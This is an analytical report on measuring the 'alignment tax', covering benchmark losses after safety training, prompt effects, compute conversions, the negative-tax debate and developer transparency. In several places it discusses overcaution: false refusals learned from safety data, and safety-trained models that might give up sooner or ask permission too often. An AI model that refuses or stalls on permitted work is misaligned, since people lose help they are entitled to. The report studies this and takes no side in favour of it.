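| Version | AIME'24 (%) | GPQA (%) | MATH500 (%) | Average (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
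|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

SafeChain lowered the average by 7.1 points and DirectRefusal lowered it by 30.9. After DirectRefusal, the model did worse than before any reasoning training. Someone who compared only the original assistant with the SafeChain version would see a 15.5-point gain and miss the 7.1-point loss.

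The losses are too large to be chance. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so the drop from 40% to 30% there is a difference of three problems, but scores also fell on the other two tests, which together have hundreds of questions.

It is less clear that safety training caused the losses. The 1,000 examples in DirectRefusal also trained the model to reason briefly, and reasoning models do badly at mathematics when they don't reason at length, as Qwen3's non-thinking mode shows. Training on 1,000 harmless questions with equally short reasoning might have done similar damage. The main experiments don't include this control, so they can't separate the effects of learning to refuse and learning to reason less.

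The other two models' GPQA scores, shown in the table, give further reason to doubt that the loss is a fixed consequence of making a model safer.

| Model | Version | GPQA (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Before safety training | 55.6 | 50.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SafeChain | 54.5 | 42.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DirectRefusal | 40.4 | 6.3 |
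| LIMO-32B | Before safety training | 49.5 | 29.5 |
| LIMO-32B | SafeChain | 41.4 | 30.5 |
| LIMO-32B | DirectRefusal | 34.8 | 1.2 |

After training on SafeChain, the DeepSeek model answered only two fewer of 198 questions correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the drop was small because another DeepSeek reasoning model wrote the SafeChain data, so the examples resembled what the model would have written itself. LIMO-32B's score fell 8 points after training on SafeChain, and the model became no safer. This looks more like damage from unfamiliar data than a trade-off between safety and reasoning.

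### Adding alignment data during pretraining

For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, about 1% of that text was synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well in difficult situations. All the models then received the same post-training, which included fine-tuning on 150,000 safety examples.

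The documents had a large effect on the behaviour the researchers were trying to change. The researchers gave the models questions with one well-behaved option and one harmful but tempting option. Before post-training, the documents reduced the share of harmful choices from 45% to 9%. After post-training, with a prompt that asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the share was 34% without the documents and 9% with them.

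The model trained without the documents averaged 49% on seven ordinary benchmarks, compared with 45% for the model that saw them throughout pretraining and 47% for two models that saw them only near the end. The model that saw them throughout scored 11 points lower than the model without them on both ARC Easy, which has school science questions, and PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects. Its 55% on PIQA is close to guessing, since each question has two options. Both late-stage models scored 47% on MMLU, down from 53% without the documents, although the researchers describe MMLU scores as largely consistent.

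The design holds nearly everything else constant, but each model was trained only once because a single run took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, so the variation between identical runs is unknown. A model whose training data contained less text about AI averaged 48%, which suggests that one-point differences mean little. The researchers also trained a model on documents about badly behaved AI systems but give no benchmark scores for it. Those scores would have shown whether the losses come from the message of the documents or from adding synthetic text to a carefully tuned mixture. OpenAI later included this control in an experiment with similar documents and reported no significant difference in capability.

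### One preference dataset, three different losses

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, shows that a measured loss can depend strongly on the task. He trained Qwen3.5-4B with a form of DPO that also rewards the model for reproducing the preferred answers. The training changed only added weights, equal to 0.034% of the model's parameters, and used 549 pairs of answers about company financial filings. In 378 pairs, the preferred answer was long and detailed and the rejected one was shorter and vaguer. In the other 171, the rejected answer called the wrong software tool.

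Yuan repeated the training eight times with different random seeds and tested each result on three tasks with 160 questions each.

| Task | Before (%) | After, average of eight runs (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract three facts from a filing | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 |
| Call the right tool in a fixed format | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 |
| Assign a question to one of five categories | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 |

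The average loss over the three tasks is 11.4 points, which is not representative of any one task. The loss on the third task also varied a lot between runs. Final scores ranged from 49% to 77%, so a single training run could have shown a loss as small as 17 points or as large as 45.

Yuan decided beforehand to call an ability preserved only if the whole 90% confidence interval for its change lay within 5 points of zero. This standard is stricter than finding no significant difference, which can also happen when a test is too weak to detect a change. Fact extraction met the standard, with an interval from −2.1 to +1.0. Tool calling narrowly missed it because one of its intervals reached −5.3.

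The scoring method also affected these results. Partway through training, fact extraction scored 62% under a strict comparison with the expected text. Most of the errors were harmless differences, such as "Item 1" in place of "1", and counting those as correct raised the score to 99%. The decline on the third task was mostly real. By the end of training, the model chose a wrong but valid category for 26% of questions and invented a category for another 11%.

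Training on long, detailed answers probably interfered with a task that requires only a label. Yuan presents this explanation tentatively, because three tasks can't establish it and performance on fact extraction held up without any matching training data. The preferences concern style and choice of tools, so the 30-point loss came from preference training unrelated to safety.

### Where outsiders and developers disagree

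The independent studies support several findings from developers' reports. Post-training often raises mathematics scores but lowers some knowledge scores, and small models tend to lose more, as Anthropic found in 2022. *CapTrack*, however, reports no consistent effect of model size. OpenAI had both the base and post-trained models' answers to GPT-4's exams, so it could have counted the changed answers without further testing.

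The results differ most on the effect of safety training. OpenAI's o3-mini lost 0.1 points on MMLU, while the s1.1 model lost 7 to 31 points on harder tests. The choice of tests explains part of this gap, since a model that reasons less will lose more points on competition mathematics than on general knowledge. The difference in training probably explains more. Huang and colleagues trained the finished s1.1 model on safety data alone, whereas DeepSeek kept rewarding correct answers while it trained R1 to be harmless, which would counteract such losses.

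Developers also choose which models to release. A company that saw its reasoning model lose 31 points would change the safety data and try again, and the failed version would never appear in a technical report. The figures in those reports therefore come from training recipes that passed the developer's tests, while an academic experiment often shows the result of a first attempt. Both are informative, but the academic result poorly predicts the loss in a released model.

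Model size also makes the forecast harder. A larger model can better tell a dangerous request from a harmless one, as Meta found with Llama 3, and it may have more room to learn new behaviour without disturbing old abilities. Both would make the loss smaller. But a frontier model can also do things that a model with 4 or 7 billion parameters can't, such as working on a software project for hours. If safety training made the frontier model give up sooner or ask for permission too often, a test on a small model could not reveal that loss. Repeating one controlled experiment at several sizes would show whether small models overstate or understate the loss in larger ones, but each run at 6.9 billion parameters takes 20,000 chip-hours, which few groups outside the large companies could afford.

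## What the published figures can support as an estimate of the alignment tax

Developers' published figures can support a rough estimate of the alignment tax for one model on one test, but not for a model as a whole. The most informative pair of scores, for OpenAI's o3-mini, suggests that safety training lowered its score on a test of general knowledge by about as much as cutting training compute by a few per cent would. Most other pairs either mix safety training with other changes or depend so much on the prompt that the same models can show a large loss or a gain.

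A reader can treat the difference between a base model's score and its post-trained version's score as an alignment tax only after establishing that safety training caused it and that the developer tested both versions equally well. The reader also has to judge how much the lost points matter and how far to trust the figures.

### Whether safety training caused the change

GPT-4's average exam score rose by 0.3 points after post-training, but OpenAI has published nothing that separates the effect of safety training from that of the rest of post-training.

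Comparing models with and without safety training avoids most of this problem. When a developer doesn't publish such a pair, readers need to know what each training stage was for, and they often don't. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose about their main models. Roughly half described their training stages and what each stage was meant to teach, a smaller share than in earlier editions. Seven listed the capabilities they had trained for in post-training, and eight listed the safety measures they had applied there. Without both lists, a reader can't tell, for example, whether a drop in translation scores came from safety training or from a new emphasis on programming.

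### Whether both versions had an equally good test

InstructGPT's scores on DROP, the reading test, show how much the estimated alignment tax depends on the prompt. OpenAI tested GPT-3 and the final version of InstructGPT both with and without worked examples, so there are four ways to pair the scores. The table shows the apparent change from GPT-3 to InstructGPT for each pairing.

| | GPT-3 with examples (35.3) | GPT-3 without examples (27.5) |
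|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT with examples (33.3) | −1.9 | +5.8 |
| InstructGPT without examples (15.2) | −20.0 | −12.3 |

Here, the common practice of giving worked examples only to the base model would make a loss of 2 points appear as a loss of 20. Giving them only to the post-trained model would make it appear as a gain.

Changing the prompt can improve a model's score more than a large increase in training compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares published results for GPT-3 models of several sizes. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the 6.7-billion-parameter model with one worked example in its prompt beat the 175-billion-parameter model with none. All GPT-3 models were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger model had used about 26 times as much compute. On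 two other tests, adding examples improved scores only about as much as doubling the compute.

It also matters whether both versions reason before answering. On two sets of school mathematics problems, step-by-step reasoning improved the performance of Google's PaLM model about as much as using nine times the compute would have. On MMLU, using results from more recent models, Davidson and colleagues estimated that the gain was equivalent to only 1.2 times the compute. Letting only one version reason would therefore distort a comparison in mathematics far more than one in general knowledge.

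Using the same prompt for both versions favours whichever version the prompt suits. It is better to give each version its own best prompt, chosen with equal effort on separate practice questions. The result can still be disputed, since nobody can prove that they have found the best prompt. Publishing the scores for every combination of version and prompt, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, lets readers see how much the choice of prompt matters.

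Testers can also avoid written answers by reading the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers, as Plečko and colleagues did. This removes differences in format, but it prevents the assistant from reasoning first, and post-training may have distorted the probabilities.

Base models are also becoming a less consistent starting point. Alibaba reports using earlier Qwen models to write trillions of tokens of pretraining text for Qwen3, including question-and-answer pairs and instructions. A base model trained on such text has already had some training as an assistant, so it should need fewer worked examples than GPT-3 did, and post-training will seem to add less. A small gain from base model to assistant in 2026 is therefore not directly comparable to a small gain in 2022.

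A base model may have no meaningful score on tasks that require many steps with software tools. Davidson and colleagues decline to estimate the compute equivalent of such tools where a plain language model could not attempt the task. Estimating the alignment tax on these tasks therefore requires comparing two assistants, one with safety training and one without.

### Converting lost points into compute

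A loss of 3 points means little by itself, because 3 points might be easy to gain on one test and very hard on another. Converting the loss into training compute puts different tests on a common scale. The usual assumption is that a score rises by a fixed number of points, s, each time compute grows tenfold. If D is the change in score after training, with a loss counted as negative, then recovering the loss requires:

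s × log₁₀(compute multiple) = −D

compute multiple = 10^(−D/s)

These estimates assume that s is 10, meaning that a tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points. The interval for the change in GPT-4's exam average ran from −2.3 to +2.9 points. At the lower end, the released model would need 10^0.23, or 1.7, times the training compute to match its base version. At the upper end, the multiple is 10^−0.29, or about 0.5, so post-training raised the average by as much as doubling the compute would. The loss of 3 to 5 points that Nori and colleagues reported on medical questions gives a multiple of 2.0 to 3.2.

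These figures depend heavily on s, as the table shows.

| Result | Change (points) | s = 5 | s = 10 | s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 exams, lower end of interval | −2.3 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 exams, upper end of interval | +2.9 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4 medical questions, smaller loss | −3 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4 medical questions, larger loss | −5 | 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| o3-mini on MMLU, average | −0.14 | 1.07 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
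| o3-mini on MMLU, lower end of interval | −0.31 | 1.15 | 1.07 | 1.04 |

Halving s squares the compute multiple. This hardly changes the o3-mini results, but it raises the multiple for the larger medical loss from about 3 to 10. Only the o3-mini rows compare models with and without safety training. The GPT-4 rows measure the loss or gain from post-training as a whole, and the medical ones also depend on the prompt.

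An s of 10 is reasonable for a general test, though not for any particular one. On MMLU, the base Llama 3.1 models scored 62.8% with 8 billion parameters and 74.0% with 70 billion. If both models saw the same amount of text, that is about 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Davidson and colleagues cite a mathematics test on which 200 times the compute raised the score by 20 points, or about 9 points per tenfold increase. For a test of multi-step question answering, they used 15 points, based only on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and called the resulting estimate very uncertain.

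Outsiders can't calculate s for GPT-4's exams because OpenAI has not said how much compute it used to train the model. This omission is common. Of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored, only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute used in the final training run.

### The compute-equivalent gain

The conversion is a version of the compute-equivalent gain, which Davidson and colleagues introduced to compare improvements made after pretraining. They define it in four steps:

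1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C.
2. Apply the improvement to the model and measure its score again.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that would bring a model to this new score without the improvement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If fine-tuning raises a model's score to that of a model trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5. If fine-tuning lowers the score, the gain is below 1. When the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, the compute multiple for an alignment tax is the inverse of the gain, so a gain of 0.5 corresponds to a multiple of 2.

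On a curve, the extra compute a safety-trained model needs to match a model without safety training can differ from the compute the other model could give up and still match the safety-trained one. Davidson and colleagues point out the same ambiguity in their own measure. The formula also assumes that the tax stays the same as a model grows. Anthropic found in 2022 that small models lost a lot from alignment training and large ones little or nothing. Where that happens, a larger model would recover the loss partly because its tax is smaller, so the formula overstates the compute needed.

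Davidson and colleagues mostly compared pairs of models instead of fitting a line. They looked for a small model with an improvement that beat a larger model without it, which shows that the improvement is worth at least the ratio of their compute. The same method would work for the alignment tax. If a 30-billion-parameter model without safety training matched a 70-billion-parameter model with it, and both had trained on the same text, the tax would be about 2.3 times the compute. Researchers could estimate the tax this way without assuming a value for s, but they would need to train models of several sizes with and without safety training.

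A compute multiple also helps in comparing losses on different tests, but it is a poor guide to the cost of fixing them. Davidson and colleagues estimate that all of InstructGPT's post-training used about 0.3% as much compute as its pretraining. A developer that lost 3 points in safety training would adjust the training data and try again rather than double the size of its next pretraining run.

### Where the conversion fails

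Scores stop rising in a straight line as they approach 100%. Suppose a test follows an S-shaped curve and gains 10 points per tenfold increase in compute around the middle. The same 1-point loss then converts very differently along the curve:

| Score before | Score after | Compute multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49% | 1.3 |
| 90% | 89% | 1.8 |
| 97% | 96% | 5.6 |
| 99% | 98% | 57 |

When scores are near the maximum, one or two badly written questions could change the result by a factor of ten. A saturated test can also hide a tax entirely, because a model that has lost some ability may still answer every question correctly. Tests now saturate quickly. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns*, scores on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs that OpenAI used for its o1 and o3-mini comparisons, rose from 60% to nearly 100%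 in a year. A test that can support an estimate now could therefore be useless for that purpose a year later.

The formula also fails when more compute doesn't raise the score. Davidson and colleagues estimated the value of step-by-step reasoning on Aqua, a set of algebra problems, for a 52-billion-parameter model. They got 0.05, which would mean that reasoning wasted 95% of the compute. The estimate was this low because a 175-billion-parameter model had scored lower than the smaller one, so the fitted line sloped downwards. They call this estimate meaningless. When they fitted a line to results for a mathematics-trained version of PaLM, they got gains as high as 1.2 million times the compute, and concluded that a straight line probably didn't describe those tests well.

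Calibration has the same problem. Base models tend to be well calibrated whatever their size, so the formula divides by a slope close to zero. The 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 had an expected calibration error only 0.9 points lower than the 8-billion-parameter version, or roughly 1 point per tenfold increase in compute. Post-training raised the smaller model's error by 5.2 points with a plain prompt, which the formula converts into a compute multiple of about 160,000. For Gemma 3, the larger base model was worse calibrated than the smaller one, so the formula would imply using less compute. Neither result is meaningful, since a developer would fix poor calibration by rescaling the model's confidence or changing the reward.

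False refusals, such as those Llama 2 learned from its safety data, cannot naturally be expressed as a multiple of pretraining compute, because more pretraining would not undo them. Davidson and colleagues excluded measures of safety, fairness and alignment from their calculations because these are less related to capability.

An estimate of the alignment tax should include both the loss of ability, which may be expressible as the compute needed to make up for it, and changes in calibration and refusals, which can't be expressed that way. Adding these together would require deciding how many needless refusals are as bad as losing a point on a mathematics test, and a hospital and a software company would reasonably decide differently.

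### The argument that the tax is negative

Some people argue that there is no alignment tax. *The case for a negative alignment tax* claims that alignment has made almost all leading models more capable. It cites the released GPT-4 as an example, calling it far more useful and far more aligned than its base model. The essay also points out that every major AI company uses RLHF, including some that seem to care little about alignment, and argues that the technique would not have spread so widely if it reduced capability.

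RLHF began partly as alignment research, and companies adopted it because people preferred the results. If alignment means doing what users want, then teaching a model to follow instructions is alignment, and it clearly makes the model more useful.

But the gains cited in this argument come from all of post-training, and alignment is only part of that. One commenter replied that a model whose raters were told to reward only helpful answers and ignore harmlessness would probably be no less capable and might be more so. That helpful-only model is the right baseline for measuring how much safety training reduces capability, because the released GPT-4 could be much more useful than its base model and still less useful than a helpful-only GPT-4. The essay's defenders answered that RLHF by its nature improves capability and alignment together, and that it changes far more than whether a model will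 use rude words. This supports RLHF as a method, but doesn't show that training for harmlessness leaves capability undiminished.

The size of the gain also depends on the measure. Davidson and colleagues used human preferences to estimate that post-training improved InstructGPT as much as using more than 3,900 times the compute would have. They warn that this estimate is too optimistic because the training directly targeted those preferences. They estimated a gain of over 130 times on three public benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, and found none on many others. Since InstructGPT's training included very little about refusing harmful requests, these figures provide almost no evidence about the alignment tax of safety training.

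The essay's other main example is OpenAI's o1, which did better than earlier models both at multi-step problems and at resisting attempts to provoke harmful answers. The essay attributes both improvements to rewarding each step of the model's reasoning. Even if that is correct, the comparison is between different models, so it can't show how much o1's safety training reduced its capabilities.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "tax". Another commenter distinguished the average effect of alignment work on a model's usefulness from the extra difficulty of building a safe, very powerful AI system instead of a dangerous one. The average effect could be positive even if the extra difficulty were large. A third commenter argued that even a helpful alignment method has a tax if the developer could have gained more capability by spending the same money elsewhere. Benchmark scores can help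 measure the effect on usefulness, but they can't measure the extra difficulty of building a safe system or the capability gained by spending the money elsewhere.

The published evidence supports a small alignment tax more than a negative one. In the o3-mini comparison, which is the closest to the commenter's test, most of the interval falls in the range of a loss. When developers report large gains, they are usually measuring from a base model.

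### What developers choose to publish

Wan and colleagues found that 12 of 13 companies reported capability tests for their main models, and noted that good results help companies sell their products. Only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. None of the 13 disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the test questions. Overlap can distort even a before-and-after comparison if the developer adds similar questions during post-training.

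Selective reporting can hide an alignment tax even if every published figure is accurate. Suppose a developer runs 20 tests, safety training lowers the true score on each by 1 point, and chance moves each result by about 2 points. If the developer publishes only the ten most favourable results, they will show an average gain of about half a point. A reader can rule this out only if the developer names its tests beforehand or publishes all of them.

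Tests of dangerous abilities create a different incentive, because a low score for the version without safety training makes it easier to argue that a model is safe to release. If developers test that version with weak tools or prompts, its score will be too low, and the measured tax will be too small or even negative. Developers could do this without intending to deceive, since drawing out a model's full ability takes time and skill.

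Missing error bars are more misleading once scores are converted to compute. GPT-4's interval of about 5 points becomes a threefold difference in compute when s is 10, and an elevenfold difference when s is 5. OpenAI gave no interval, so a reader who converts only the average gets a multiple of 0.93 and may take it for a precise result. Figures for unnamed versions, such as the "earlier version" in OpenAI's figures on GPT-4's false statements, can't be used in an estimate.

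Some of these problems would matter less if outsiders could run both versions themselves. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), drawing on the same AI Index, reports that companies most often released their 2025 models through an online service and rarely shared the training code. A company that releases weights may still withhold the base version, as Microsoft did with Phi-4, so outsiders can test only the finished assistant.

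Disclosures that make a company look worse deserve more weight. OpenAI showed that post-training damaged GPT-4's calibration, Meta reported false refusals, and Alibaba admitted that Qwen3 lost some ability in mathematics and programming. The companies had little to gain from these disclosures, so the reports are good evidence that the losses were real. They are weaker evidence about the size of the tax, because a company may be willing to admit to a small loss but not a large one.

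Admitting a weakness does not always run against a company's interest. DeepSeek's statement that safety training lowered R1's score on Chinese SimpleQA also implies that the model has more factual knowledge than its score suggests, so the statement needs the same checking as a favourable benchmark result.

### What the transparency scores show

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives each company a point for every one of 100 kinds of information it discloses. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) rightly advises caution about this drop because the criteria changed. Of the 100 items in the 2025 edition, 55 were new and only 9 were unchanged. Wan and colleagues also made several items stricter and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI.

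Some of the decline is real, since AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies on the list, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Disclosure is also low regardless of the trend, with OpenAI and Anthropic each scoring at most 3 of the 34 points for information about how they built their models, including training data and compute. These are the two companies that routinely test models without safety training, so their test results are the most relevant, but the companies disclose little of what readers need to interpret them.

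Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of how well their safety measures work, and none of the three gave outsiders enough to repeat those tests. Of the index's 100 items, the one on these tests comes closest to the alignment tax, but none covers the same model's ability before and after safety training. A company could presumably earn the point for testing by showing that harmful answers fell, without reporting what happened to its model's mathematics scores.

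The range of scores suggests that secrecy is partly a choice. IBM scored 95 out of 100 and was the only company to release code for training its model. It also put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, including $2 million for post-training and related experiments. Repeating the post-training once without the safety examples should cost less than $2 million, so a company, and perhaps a well-funded outside group, could afford to measure the tax directly on a small model. But IBM competes less directly to build the most advanced models, so its openness doesn't prove that OpenAI could disclose as much at no commercial cost.

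### Rules and outside evaluators

Wan and colleagues say that policymakers in several places now require companies to draft and publish risk thresholds, and they mention the European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. A risk threshold is the level of danger at which a company would add safeguards to a model or withhold it. A company can meet such a requirement without publishing any scores for its base model.

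Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher on the index than those that hadn't. The difference came mostly from information about matters such as usage policies, which doesn't help estimate an alignment tax. The code may not have caused the difference, since more open companies may have been more willing to sign.

Outside evaluators could do more, because they don't need a company to release its unsafe versions to the public. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to admit them. To measure a tax, the evaluators would need access to the released model and to either a version from just before safety training or a helpful-only version built in the same way. They would also need permission to publish ordinary scores, because evaluators who can report only whether a model is dangerous might measure the tax but be unable to disclose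 its size.

### What a usable disclosure would contain

Developers already run most of the necessary tests. A disclosure that supported an estimate of the tax would include:

- scores for two versions of a model that differ only in safety training, with a description of the safety data and rewards;
- the exact checkpoints tested, and any other differences between them;
- results for both versions with and without worked examples, and with and without reasoning, along with the prompts and sampling settings;
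- a list of tests chosen in advance, none of them close to saturation, with every result published;
- the number of questions and attempts, a margin of error, and a count of the answers that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right;
- refusals counted separately from mistakes, together with calibration and the false refusal rate for each version;
- scores and training compute for at least three sizes of the same model, so that readers can calculate s instead of assuming it.
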